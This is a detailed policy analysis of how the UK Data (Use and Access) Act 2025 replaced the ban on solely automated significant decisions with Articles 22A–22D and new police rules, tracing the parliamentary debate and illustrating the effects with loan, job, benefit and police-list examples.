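The Regulatory Policy Committee rated the October 2024 assessment fit for purpose but, in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), asked for more evidence for some of the assumptions about legal costs. It also reported that a digital map of underground pipes and cables accounted for £188.8 million of the £208.5 million in net direct savings to business each year, and that digital identity services accounted for most of the bill's wider benefits.

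DSIT's totals also left out the risk that the UK would lose its EU adequacy status. Personal data flows freely from the EU to the UK because the European Commission has decided that British law offers adequate protection. DSIT estimated that losing this status would cost between £190 million and £460 million at once, and £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. It did not estimate how likely this was, and maintained that the reforms were compatible with the EU's criteria. Even the lowest figure for lost exports is nearly ten times the annual benefit DSIT expected from all three AI measures.

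### Why ministers wanted the change

Growth was the most consistent motive, given as a reason by the taskforce and both governments. In 2022 ministers hoped that automated decisions would free employees for "more productive, higher growth activities". But DSIT's figures give little support for changing Article 22 on these grounds. If the article had been as burdensome and costly as the taskforce claimed, the compliance saving would probably have been larger than £64 per business.

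Divergence from the EU mattered mainly to the Conservatives. In *Letter from Lord Frost to Sir Iain Duncan Smith* (2021), the Cabinet Office minister Lord Frost thanked the taskforce for helping the government use the "opportunities and freedoms" of leaving the EU. In its 2022 response, the government criticised "overcautious, unclear EU-derived rules" when discussing research. Labour kept the reform but justified it on other grounds. DSIT did not list divergence among the objectives of the 2024 bill, and it wanted to preserve the free flow of data from Europe.

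Ministers of both parties also wanted to make the law clearer, and they had better evidence that this was needed. Respondents to the 2021 consultation were unsure what "solely" meant and how much human involvement would take a decision outside the article. Some thought that whether an effect was significant depended heavily on context. But ministers could have made the law clearer by defining these terms and keeping the ban. Clause 80 instead lifted most of the ban and let ministers define meaningful human involvement later if they wished.

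Public-sector efficiency is harder to connect with this clause. The Law Society Gazette's commentator thought the Conservatives saw Article 22 as an obstacle to efficient digital public services, and Labour said its bill would support "a modern digital government". But DSIT's examples of that aim were an electronic register of births and deaths and common standards for health and care suppliers, and its estimates for the AI measures cover only businesses. Public bodies may still have had much to gain because, as Clement-Jones told the Lords, they were increasingly using automated tools in welfare, immigration and policing.

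### The case for and against clause 80

At the bill's second reading in the Lords on 19 November 2024, Baroness Jones argued mainly that it would make the law clearer. She said organisations did not know when they could automate decisions, which led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement". Under the bill, people would have a right to be told about a decision, make representations and obtain human intervention, and human involvement would count only if it was meaningful. Privacy Laws & Business' *House of Lords debates the UK's new Data Bill* quotes the speech.

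This was probably the government's best argument. Article 22 did give controllers a reason to add a nominal reviewer, as the dispute over Uber's staff in Kraków showed. A controller that may lawfully automate has less reason to pretend that a person decided. It still has some reason, because pretending can let it avoid the new safeguards, which apply only to solely automated decisions.

The Conservative peer Lord Holmes summed up the clause's message to the individual as "It's over to you, pal". He asked in *Data (Use and Access) Bill – Second Reading* how people could assert a right if they did not know that a machine had been involved. The duty to tell people about decisions partly addresses this concern, but he also wanted everyone affected to receive a personalised explanation. His amendments, published by the UK Parliament, would have required the controller to explain which data had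 probably influenced the decision or what change would have produced a better result. The CJEU suggested a similar explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a few months later.

Supporters and opponents also disagreed about which decisions were risky. The trade association techUK backed the clause in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), welcoming what it called a risk-based approach that separated low-risk from high-risk uses. The children's charity 5Rights pointed out in *Data Use and Access Bill 2024* (2024) that the prohibition would survive only for decisions based on special category data. Clement-Jones noted that such data did not include postcode, nationality or sex.

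The type of data is a poor guide to risk. An employer can dismiss someone by algorithm using only attendance records and customer ratings, which are not special category data, and the consequences are much more serious than those of many decisions that do use such data. The bill kept the significance test, but for decisions that used no special category data, the test no longer determined whether the controller needed an exception, only who received the safeguards.

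Many civil society organisations opposed the clause, including Liberty, Privacy International, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers' rights over their data. In September 2024, before the bill was published, the Open Rights Group coordinated a letter to the Secretary of State. The signatories accepted that AI has benefits, but feared that people would be "forced to prove their innocence when machines get it wrong".

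The ICO's position is less clear. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron complained that the regulator had "agreed to the downgrading of protections" on automated decisions in the new bill. That is a critic's description, but if it is accurate, the ICO had changed its position considerably since 2021, when it wanted Article 22 to cover more decisions.

### Amendments in the Lords

Peers debated clause 80 on 16 December 2024 in Grand Committee, which does not vote, so they used the session to test the government's reasoning. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, called the weakening of Article 22 a "retrograde step" (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate*, 2024). He saw no justification for it when nobody knew how far AI would extend what machines could decide. His amendment would have kept human intervention in a wider range of cases.

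Clement-Jones proposed that human involvement should count as meaningful only if the reviewer understood the data and had the competence, training and authority to alter the decision. Another of his amendments would have prohibited processing that breached the Equality Act. He reminded Baroness Jones that she had tabled both amendments herself when Labour was in opposition. The Conservatives also sought stronger safeguards once they were out of office. Their government had written the earlier version of the clause, but by January 2025 they were proposing amendments on the nature of human intervention.

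A further amendment would have extended the rules to "predominantly" automated decisions. According to Clement-Jones's summary in a later speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, the minister argued that such decisions already involve meaningful human oversight. This is true under the bill's definition, because a decision without such oversight is solely automated. But the scope of the rules then depends on the word "meaningful", which the government also declined to define in the bill. Baroness Jones preferred to let the Secretary of State define it through regulations. Clement-Jones objected that this would leave an important policy choice to ministers, with too little parliamentary oversight.

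On discrimination, the minister replied that data protection law already required controllers to comply with the Equality Act. Clement-Jones thought this was not enough without compulsory checks for bias, because a person refused by an algorithm rarely has the information to show that it treats one group worse than another.

A separate amendment on workplace decisions would have required employers to assess the effects on workers in advance and to keep monitoring those effects. It drew on research by the Institute for the Future of Work, which found that data protection impact assessments did little for employees because employers did not have to disclose them. The institute's work covered hiring, pay, the allocation of tasks, surveillance and dismissal, where some harms can be left uncovered by both data protection and employment law.

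At report stage in January 2025, Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to delete the clause. He also asked for a definition of meaningful human involvement within six months of the Act, or a published explanation of why none was needed. He welcomed the government's earlier promise of an ICO code of practice on automated decisions, but asked whether it would address the definition.

Another of his amendments would have required public authorities to publish details of the automated systems they use. Baroness Freeman, a crossbench peer, also wanted them to publish how well the systems worked. The minister had advised peers in committee to wait for a new set of transparency records, so Freeman read them. The record for a government tool that finds potential exporters listed the tests its developers had used but not the results. Another, for an object detection trial in Cambridgeshire, gave only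 the supplier's own figure, an average precision of 43.5 per cent in a testing environment. Her examples did not involve decisions about individuals, but they showed that official records could omit the information a person would need to challenge a system.

The clause survived. The Lords finished with the bill in February 2025, and it went to the Commons.

### From the Commons to Royal Assent

Before the Commons debated the bill in February, delli Santi urged MPs on behalf of the Open Rights Group to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions (*Briefing*, 2025). A Commons committee began examining the bill line by line on 4 March, according to the law firm Kennedys (*The Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2025). By May, the two Houses were exchanging amendments on other matters, such as how digital identity services should handle data about a person's sex.

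The bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, just over four years after the taskforce published its report. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not add the requirement for a competent reviewer that Baroness Jones had proposed.

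## What the UK Act changed for companies and civil public bodies

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They have applied since 5 February 2026 to companies, charities and civil public bodies such as councils and benefit offices. The police and the intelligence services have their own provisions. The new articles are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), so the old rule still governs a decision made in January 2026.

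### What a controller must now ask

Before letting software make a decision about a person, a controller must check whether the decision is significant. Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant effect". This is the old test in slightly different words, so the Article 29 Working Party's examples of credit, jobs and benefits remain a useful guide. Decisions that aren't significant fall outside the new articles, as they did the old one. When techUK argued for the reform, it expected low-risk automation to spread, such as service personalisation, faster logins and initial credit eligibility checks. Personalisation and logins would rarely have been significant enough for Article 22 to restrict them.

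If the decision is significant, the controller asks whether a person is meaningfully involved in taking it. The Working Party's guidance already required this, and the Act now puts it in the statute. Anyone applying the test must now also consider how far the decision is reached by profiling. If a lender's employee sees only a risk score before approving a refusal, her decision depends almost wholly on profiling, and the lender would struggle to call her involvement meaningful. The score matters less if she also reads the applicant's bank statements and telephones him. But the Act does not specify how much profiling is too much, or how to weigh it against a reviewer's training and authority.

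The new articles do not define "decision" either. A British court could therefore follow the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment and treat a credit agency's score as a decision in its own right, or it could look only at what the lender's staff did with the score.

Articles 22B and 22C do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, warns that many automated systems outside these rules still require human review and transparency about how they work, under wider data protection law or other public sector rules.

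If no one is meaningfully involved in a decision, the controller must check whether the decision relies, even partly, on special category data. If it does, Article 22B bars the decision unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is that the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law, and that the use of the special category data is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

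The Act largely keeps the old restriction on decisions that use sensitive data, but its wording is stricter on one point. Under the old article, a controller that could rely on the contract exception needed explicit consent only for the sensitive data. A controller that relies on consent now needs it for everything the decision uses, including ordinary details such as an address or work history.

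The Act also created a new lawful basis, Article 6(1)(ea), for "recognised legitimate interests". A controller that relies on its ordinary legitimate interests must weigh them against the interests of the person concerned. It can skip that step for recognised interests, which are purposes listed in an annex to the UK GDPR. They include national security, crime detection and safeguarding, as delli Santi noted in his briefing to MPs. Article 22B bars a solely automated significant decision if the decision-maker relies on this new basis for any of the processing behind it. For example, a bank could not use it to let software close the accounts of suspected fraudsters. The bank could rely on its ordinary legitimate interests instead, but it would have to weigh them against the customers' interests. Ministers can add purposes to the list by regulation, and the bar would cover those as well.

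A decision that passes all these tests still needs the safeguards in Article 22C. The controller must have measures that give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards apply whichever lawful basis the controller uses, and whether or not the data are sensitive.

Article 22C does not specify when the controller must tell the person or who must review the decision, and it does not suspend the decision during the review. The word "meaningful" in Article 22A applies to the original decision. Article 22C does not repeat it for the later intervention, although the Act's police provisions require meaningful involvement in one kind of reconsideration. A court might well read the same standard into Article 22C, since a review by someone who cannot change the result would hardly enable anyone to contest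 it.

Schedule 6 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* extends the UK GDPR's general deadline for answering people's requests, normally one month, to requests made under the new articles. It also makes breaches of Articles 22B and 22C subject to the higher band of fines, up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

### The reversal

The old text, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces, opened with the data subject's "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. The new articles contain no such right. Schedule 6 also replaced the phrase with a "right to protection in accordance with" Articles 22A to 22D in a separate provision on the rules that multinational groups adopt for transferring data abroad.

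Under the old rule, read as a ban, a controller could not automate a significant decision unless one of the three exceptions applied. According to the government's commentary, UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024), automated decision-making of this kind "is not restricted to those three circumstances" any more. Unless the decision uses special category data, a controller may rely on any lawful basis in Article 6 except recognised legitimate interests. It no longer has to show that a contract makes automation necessary, or ask anyone's permission. A company whose only justification is that automation is cheaper and quicker can now automate the decision, provided its interest outweighs those of the people affected and it offers the safeguards.

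Uber's Dutch fine illustrates the difference. If a company in Britain today let software suspend and remove drivers using only ratings and trip records, the automation would not in itself be unlawful. To find a breach, the regulator would have to show that the company had withheld the safeguards or broken another rule, such as the duty to use data fairly. The regulator could still make a finding like the Dutch one that Uber had told drivers too little.

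The law firm Travers Smith, in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, calls this one of the most transformative parts of the Act, and Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* (2025) says it opens "new strategic opportunities" for businesses. The minister Baroness Jones described it more modestly. She told peers in committee that the clause was an attempt to ensure meaningful human involvement, so that "people's futures are not being decided by an automated machine", according to Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*.

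Public Law Project, a legal charity that challenges unfair decisions by public bodies, replied that the clause defined meaningful involvement but no longer required it for most decisions. An employer that had a junior clerk approve every rejection without reading the applications used to risk breaking the ban. Now, if the applications contain no special category data, the clerk's failure to read them only means that the employer must give applicants the safeguards. Public Law Project was right, and the minister's description fits only the decisions that Article 22B still restricts.

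### Three decisions under both rules

The effect of the change depends on who is deciding and what data they use. The table compares three decisions that software makes with no meaningful human involvement. It treats the old Article 22 as a ban.

| Decision | Under Article 22 | Under Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| A lender refuses a loan, using no special category data | Lawful only if necessary for the contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The applicant could ask for human review. | Lawful on any basis except recognised legitimate interests. The applicant can ask for human review. |
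| An employer rejects a job application, using health data in it | Lawful only under one of the same exceptions, with either explicit consent to the use of the health data or a substantial public interest set out in law. | Lawful only with explicit consent to the use of all the data, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by law and there is also a substantial public interest. |
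| A public body cuts a benefit as a sanction, using no special category data | In practice, lawful only if a law authorised the automated decision. The body had to notify the claimant in writing, and the claimant had a month to ask it to think again. | The body can rely on its public task. It must provide the Article 22C safeguards, but the Act prescribes no written notice. |

A lender that already had a good case under the contract exception gains little from the reform. Its customers lose little, because they can still ask for a person to review a refusal. The change matters for a lender with only a few large applications, because it would have found it hard to show that automation was necessary. Such a lender used to need either the applicant's explicit consent or an employee who really considered the case. It now needs neither, and a person considers the case only if the applicant asks.

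The loan applicant may be better informed than before. Article 22C requires the lender to provide information about decisions "taken in relation to the data subject", which seems to mean the individual refusal. Under the old contract exception, the lender had to say that it made automated decisions and explain their logic, but no provision expressly required it to tell the applicant afterwards that software had made the decision to refuse the loan.

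The job applicant formally keeps most of the old protection. Suppose she explains in her application that she spent a year out of work during cancer treatment, and the employer's software reads this and ranks her too low for an interview. The decision then rests partly on health data. The employer could seek her explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, which is difficult when refusing would end her chance of the job. Few private employers could show a substantial public interest in rejecting applicants by machine. Most would therefore have to put a person in charge of the decision or exclude the health data.

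The employer could delete the sentence about cancer, but this may not help her if the software still marks applicants down for a year's gap in employment. The employer could then argue that it had used only her work history and that Article 22B did not apply. She would still have the Article 22C safeguards and the protection of equality law, but she would need to know why the software had ranked her low to use either effectively.

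Public Law Project gave two real examples of this problem. In 2020, an algorithm lowered the A-level results of disadvantaged students in England without using sensitive data. In the Netherlands, a fraud detection system called SyRI led officials to the homes of innocent migrants based on data such as water bills. The government's impact assessment accepted that full automation created a risk of discrimination and treated the restriction on special category data as a way to reduce it. If Public Law Project's descriptions are accurate, that restriction would not have covered either system.

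A benefit sanction is a cut in payments for breaking a condition, such as attending an appointment. The old ban may have mattered less for sanctions than it seems, because a public body could avoid it wherever a law authorised the automated decision. Claimants did lose section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the new Act repealed. Section 14 applied only to decisions authorised by law, so it protected benefit claimants and taxpayers more than bank customers. It required written notice and gave claimants a more precise right to have the decision reconsidered than the right to "human intervention" in Article 22C. But claimants had only a month to ask for reconsideration, and Article 22C sets no such limit.

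The change is larger where no law authorised the automated decision. The public body still needs a legal power to impose the sanction, but data protection law no longer requires that power to allow automated decisions.

In a February 2025 notice quoted by Public Law Project, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most working-age benefits, described an "overall strategy of keeping humans in the loop on any decision". If its staff are meaningfully involved in every sanction, Articles 22B and 22C do not apply to sanctions. But for decisions that use no special category data, human involvement is now a policy the department can change, whereas the old article made it the default in law.

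### Who defines meaningful human involvement

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations declaring that there is or is not meaningful human involvement in a particular kind of case. A parallel power covers which decisions have a "similarly significant effect". Both powers can widen or narrow the rules. Ministers could declare that a reviewer who sees only a score is not meaningfully involved, which would give more people the safeguards. They could also declare that an employee's approval of a batch of automated refusals is meaningful involvement. The people refused would then lose the safeguards and, if the decisions used special category data, the protection of Article 22B.

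The government's memorandum on the bill's delegated powers explains why ministers wanted this power. Profiling takes many forms and influences decisions to different degrees, and the technology changes faster than Parliament can pass Acts. Ministers could use regulations to settle particular cases as evidence accumulated. The memorandum gives no example of a case that ministers already wanted to settle.

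A third power, concerning the safeguards, gives ministers less freedom. The Conservatives' earlier bill would have let ministers "vary" the safeguards. Their department claimed that they could not use this power to weaken anyone's protection. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee disagreed in its *10th Report of Session 2023–24* (February 2024), because ministers could have limited a safeguard to certain decisions or circumstances.

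Labour's Act largely meets that objection. Ministers may make regulations that add safeguards, specify how and when controllers must provide them, and declare that a particular measure is inadequate, but the regulations may not amend Article 22C. According to the memorandum, the government left out a fixed time limit because a month might suit some sectors and be far too long in others, and it intended regulations to deal with specific circumstances. They could, for example, require a controller to provide information in writing or by a certain date, much as section 14 used to.

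However, the restriction does not cover the definitions. Ministers cannot shorten the list of safeguards, but they can declare that a routine check is meaningful, which would leave a whole class of people with no right to those safeguards. Critics raised this point about the 2024 bill, but Parliament's own specialist committee did not.

In the Lords debate of December 2024, which Parallel Parliament records, the crossbench peer Viscount Colville said he feared that regulations could let an organisation avoid the safeguards by using a nominal reviewer who lacked the time, competence or information to challenge the automated decision. He pointed to Uber's staff, whose role a Dutch court had found to be little more than symbolic. He said that if ministers declared that kind of review sufficient, British people would lose a protection that Europeans kept. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives,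 proposed deleting the regulation-making powers, although his party's bill had contained them. Labour now supported the powers, but in opposition one of its MPs had complained of "sweeping powers" for the Secretary of State, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*.

Public Law Project was equally worried about ministers' power to decide which effects are significant. It gave the example of a computer suspending someone's Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, because it predicts that they might be a fraud risk. Ministers could classify the suspension as an interim step without a significant effect, since an official will investigate later. The claimant would have no money in the meantime and no right under Article 22C to ask for a person to review the case.

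Ministers must consult the Information Commissioner before making any of these kinds of regulations, and both Houses must approve the draft. This gives Parliament more control than the other usual procedure for secondary legislation, but members can normally only accept or reject a draft, not amend it, and they very rarely reject one. *DUA Bill* (Delli Santi, 2025) cites a finding that the House of Commons had not rejected a statutory instrument since 1979, and counts 87 powers in the bill that ministers could use to change data protection law.

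A minister who wanted to treat token reviews as meaningful would still have to say so in a public document, after consulting a regulator that could object, which makes gross abuse less likely. A narrower regulation, presented as a clarification for one industry, would attract much less attention. Public Law Project proposed a sensible compromise, which Parliament did not adopt. Ministers would have kept the power to deal with particular cases, but they could not have made a regulation that treated a review as meaningful unless the reviewer met the standard Baroness Jones had proposed in opposition.

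The powers came into force in June 2025, more than seven months before the rules they can alter. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, advises controllers to watch for regulations that define "meaningful" involvement and to reassess their systems if any appear.

### Whether the safeguards make up for the ban

Ministers maintained that the reform left people properly protected. Baroness Jones told the Lords that the bill "writes the safeguards much more clearly", according to Parallel Parliament. Delli Santi replied that Articles 22A to 22C add no safeguards to those in Article 22, and so only remove protection.

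Customers and job applicants seem to gain a right to information about the individual decision, and the safeguards now apply to every controller that makes a solely automated significant decision, whatever its lawful basis. But the new text is not clearly better for people dealing with public bodies, who had a more precise right to notice under section 14. Public Law Project feared that an authority might now publish general information in an obscure online privacy notice and treat that as enough. Article 22C refers to decisions taken about the person, which counts against that reading, but a claimant who never receives a notice may not find out in time to make that argument.

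According to delli Santi, the government also argued at a ministerial meeting with campaigners that people could still opt out of automated decisions through the general right to object in Article 21 of the UK GDPR. He thought this a poor substitute, because a controller can override an objection and the person has to justify it. He overstates the second point. The person must give grounds relating to their own situation, but the controller must then show compelling reasons to continue. The more serious weakness is the right's limited scope. It applies when a controller relies on its legitimate interests or a public task, so a lender that relies on its contract with the borrower does not have to consider an objection.

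Supporters of the reform can fairly say that the old rule never gave most people a human decision-maker. Anyone whose case came under the contract exception already had to ask for a review, and a company could satisfy the rule by involving an employee whose contribution was hard to verify. Automation could also make it easier to give people reasons for decisions. Lord Lucas, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that friends of his daughter were receiving hundreds of job rejections without reasons. He said employers have no time to write to everyone, but a machine that has rejected an applicant could easily provide an explanation. If controllers used Article 22C in that way, some people would learn more about why they were rejected than recruiters had ever told them. However, the article does not expressly require reasons, and the peers who wanted the bill to require a personalised explanation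 were unsuccessful.

The objection that the burden moves to the individual is harder to answer. Under the ban, the controller had to justify automation before it started, and a regulator could act against an unjustified system even if no one had complained. Now the system is lawful from the start in most cases, and bad treatment is usually examined only if the person affected notices it, understands what happened and asks for a review. People who are ill, read English poorly or cannot wait for the money are among the least likely to do this.

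Some faults are also impossible to detect from a single case. Colville described a DWP model that assesses applications for advances on Universal Credit. The department analysed the model and found disparities by age, marital status and disability in who was most likely to be wrongly referred, although it saw no immediate concern about discrimination. A claimant who contests a referral may get her own case corrected, but only the department has the figures to show that the model makes the same mistake more often with people of her age. A duty to justify the system in advance is better suited to finding such a pattern than a right to contest one result, although the old article did not specifically require controllers to test for bias either.

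The safeguards will also depend on whether the regulator acts when controllers ignore them. Citing a freedom of information disclosure, delli Santi says the ICO acted on one of the 25,582 complaints it received from the public in 2024. The figure covers all data protection complaints and does not show how many deserved action. Even so, someone whose request for human review goes unanswered could not count on the regulator to take up the case.

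People whose cases already came under an exception have roughly equal protection, and in some respects better. Protection is weaker for everyone whose consent a controller previously needed to automate a decision about them. They used to be entitled to a person's judgement before a refusal, and now they have to ask for it afterwards.

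## What the UK Act changed for police and intelligence services

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gave police much the same rule on automated decisions as companies, with an added exemption for cases that need secrecy. The new provisions are sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which replaced sections 49 and 50 on 5 February 2026. The rule relies on people asking for human review, which requires them to know about the decision. A lender has to tell a loan applicant about an automated decision, but police sometimes have good reason not to tell a suspect, so the rule suits policing less well.

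The police rules cover what police and other criminal justice bodies do for law enforcement purposes. Lord Katz, a government whip, wrote in a letter to Lord Clement-Jones, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), that this part of the Act governs the vast majority of police data use. But a force that uses software to sift job applications follows Articles 22A to 22D, like any other employer.

### What remains of the ban

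Under the old section 49, a police force could take a significant decision by solely automated means only if a law required or authorised it. Section 50B keeps that limit only for decisions based at least partly on "sensitive processing", the police equivalent of using special category data. Sensitive processing does not include the use of arrest or conviction data. A force may therefore make a solely automated decision based on someone's arrest record and address without a law authorising the automation, although it still needs a legal basis for using the data.

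The effect of this change depends on how precise the authorising law had to be, which neither the old section nor the new one specifies. If a general power to prevent crime was enough, section 49 restricted police very little, and section 50B restricts them very little now. If the law had to provide specifically for automated decisions, police have gained a good deal of freedom.

Section 50B also allows a decision based on sensitive data if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data it is based on. The old police rule had no consent exception, but police will seldom be able to use the new one. According to the government's notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, consent is not freely given if withdrawing it would have a negative consequence for the person, as it often would for a suspect. As an example of a proper use of consent, the notes give a burglary victim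 who provides fingerprints so that officers can rule them out. Police have no contract exception, because the government thought they were unlikely ever to need one.

The test of meaningful human involvement is the same for the police as for companies, but a police decision counts as significant only if its effect on the person is adverse. The government justified this limit by saying that people are unlikely to see most police decisions about them as positive. Section 49 already required legal effects to be adverse, but it covered other significant effects whether or not they were adverse.

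The extra word "adverse" could matter to victims. If software grades a domestic abuse report as low risk and the victim waits longer for an officer, the force might argue that she has lost nothing she was entitled to. A court would probably call the delay adverse, but she would have to win that argument before section 50C gave her any safeguards.

Section 50D lets ministers define meaningful human involvement and significant effects, as they can under the civil rules, and expressly lets them amend section 50A when they do so. The power to amend is a limited addition, because ministers can change what the terms cover without rewriting the section. The breadth of the powers "could give rise to notable concern", according to the EDPB's *Opinion 27/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), which examined whether European police could keep sending data freely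 to the UK.

### When police can keep a decision secret

Section 50C normally requires a police force to provide the same four safeguards that a company must provide, including information about the decision. Section 50C(3) exempts the force from all four if it meets three conditions.

A force can use the exemption only if it is "required" for one of five reasons listed in the statute: to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, to avoid prejudicing the fight against crime or the execution of penalties, to protect public security, to safeguard national security, or to protect the rights and freedoms of others. The word "required" means that convenience should not be enough. The subsection also refers to "a significant decision" in the singular, which suggests that a force has to justify secrecy case by case and cannot adopt it for a whole system.

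The force must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable". The Act sets no deadline and does not suspend the decision in the meantime.

Finally, a human must be meaningfully involved in the reconsideration. As with the original decision, heavy reliance on profiling makes the involvement less likely to count as meaningful, so an officer who looks at the same risk score again and agrees with it has probably not done enough. But section 50D also lets ministers define meaningful involvement for the reconsideration, which is the only human check that this exemption guarantees.

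The exemption does not affect section 50B, so a decision based on sensitive data still needs consent or a law that authorises it. Section 50C does not require the force to tell the person about the decision once secrecy is no longer needed.

The government calls this the "Active Human Review exemption", while the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), a summary for law enforcement agencies, presents the reconsideration as a new safeguard. Both descriptions are partly right. An officer must reconsider the case even if nobody asks, which helps people who would never have asked. But the officer hears only the police side, so someone whose record wrongly includes another person's arrest cannot point out the mistake.

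### A name on a priority list

Suppose a police force has software that ranks everyone arrested locally in the past three years by how likely they seem to commit a burglary. Each Monday the software puts the top 50 on a priority list. Officers visit these people at home and are more likely to stop them in the street. The list includes a man whom police have arrested twice but never charged.

If nobody considers the names before the list goes out, the process has no meaningful human involvement. The same is probably true if a sergeant approves all 50 after seeing only their scores, since her decision then rests almost entirely on profiling. If she reads every file and removes some names, her involvement is meaningful, so sections 50B and 50C do not apply and the man has no right under them to be told about the list.

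The force could also argue that being on the list does not by itself affect the man, because an officer decides each time whether to visit him. The CJEU rejected a similar argument about credit scores in SCHUFA, but that ruling does not bind British courts. The man's case is stronger if officers visit nearly everyone on the list, because his inclusion then looks like a decision with a significant adverse effect.

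Before February 2026, the force would have needed a law that required or authorised such a decision. Now it needs one only if the software uses sensitive data, such as a note about the man's mental health, and he has not consented. If the software uses only arrests, addresses and ages, the force can make the decision without such a law, as long as it provides safeguards. This applies even if police have arrested members of one ethnic group more readily than others and the ranking repeats that pattern.

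The force would rather not tell him he is on the list, because a burglar who knows may move stolen goods. It relies on the exemption for preventing and detecting crime. That is plausible in the first week, but less so after three visits, because by then he knows the police are interested in him.

On Thursday, an officer reads the man's file, finds that both arrests followed a mistaken identification, and removes him from the list. But other officers had already visited him on Tuesday, and section 50C does not require anyone to tell him why they came. If the officer had been too busy to review the file until the following month, the visits would have continued. Whether an earlier review was "reasonably practicable" would depend on staffing and workload, which the man cannot see.

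### What someone can do without being told

The man can ask the force what data it holds about him, but the force may restrict its answer, as the ICO's *Law Enforcement* guidance explains. The 2025 Act also lets forces take two more months to respond if a request is complex or the person has made many. They only have to make a reasonable and proportionate search, a limit the government says already existed in case law. If the force withholds information, he can ask the ICO under section 51 of the Data Protection Act to check whether it was entitled to, though he may never learn what the force withheld.

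He can also complain to the force or go to court, for example under the Human Rights Act 1998. The force must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay. The EDPB found the available remedies largely unchanged. It also observed that the ICO tends to issue reprimands when police forces break data protection law.

He would use any of these routes only if he suspected something. Repeated visits might make him ask questions, but a victim may have no sign that software has moved them down the queue for a response.

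A public register might help a little. Katz told Clement-Jones that the government was setting one up for AI used in policing that would list each tool's purpose, risks and accountable officer. Residents could then learn that their force ranks people by burglary risk and ask about it, though they could not find out from the register whether they were on the list.

### Which police systems the change affects

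Police may have had few fully automated systems when the law changed, since the ICO had called harmful automated decisions rare in policing and most police tools seem designed to advise an officer. For example, the ICO reported on its work with West Yorkshire Police on a Domestic Abuse Assessment Tool. The force was exploring whether machine learning could improve the risk assessments that officers complete at domestic abuse incidents. The new sections do not apply if an officer really makes the assessment, but the tool's grade may become a solely automated decision if officers come to accept it every time, even if the software stays the same.

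Forces may not notice when this happens. The ICO noted in a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), that many organisations of all kinds label their systems "decision support" rather than automated decision-making. If Parliament had extended the police rules to partly automated decisions, as delli Santi wanted for the civil rules, those rules would have covered West Yorkshire's tool however carefully each officer used it.

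A police force that issued speeding fines based purely on camera evidence would now owe drivers the section 50C safeguards, if such fines count as automated decisions, as the Article 29 Working Party thought. Because facial recognition uses biometric data, software could not, on its own, take a significant decision based on a face match unless a law required or authorised the decision or the person had explicitly consented.

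Police policy is stricter than the Act. Katz wrote that all chief constables had signed a covenant requiring officers to use independent judgement rather than simply accept an AI tool's output. The government was also spending £115 million on helping police adopt AI, including through a national centre, Police.AI, that would train officers to evaluate AI output critically. These commitments should mean that humans still make many decisions. But chief constables can change a covenant more easily than Parliament can change an Act, and breaching the covenant is not in itself unlawful.

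Official guidance was not updated in time for the change in the law. Clement-Jones had asked how well officers were trained in the rules on automated decisions. Katz's reply of 10 February 2026 directed him to ICO guidance that still described section 49, which had ceased to apply five days earlier, and promised an update in the spring. In its March impact assessment, the ICO preferred a single update for police and everyone else, but its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* covers only the UK GDPR and refers police to a separate guide.

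### The government's case and the hours saved

Ministers wanted police to be "fully able to tackle crime". In the *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), the government argued that the old rules were complex and left police unsure when they could automate decisions. It used almost the same words about Article 22, which had three exceptions and had been disputed for years, but section 49, the old rule for police, had only one condition. The factsheet gives no example of a useful system that section 49 had blocked, though the rule may have discouraged forces from developing any.

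The argument about secrecy is better, because the written notice that section 50 required could warn a suspect. However, a force could avoid the notice by having an officer make the decision instead of software. The new exemption therefore helps mainly when no officer can look at a case in time, either because the decision is too urgent or because the force has too few officers.

In the *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024), the government predicted that the bill would free up to 1.5 million hours of police time and save about £42.8 million a year. Both figures come from a change to record-keeping in another part of the Act rather than from automated decisions. DSIT counted the new duty to review automated decisions as a cost to law enforcement agencies.

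Police must keep logs of how they use personal data in automated systems. Previously, an officer who looked up or disclosed someone's data had to record a reason. Section 82 of the 2025 Act removed that requirement, but the logs must still record the date, the time and, as far as possible, the identity of the officer and any recipient. The government argued that an officer who misuses a database will not write down an honest reason, and that police systems cannot easily capture reasons automatically.

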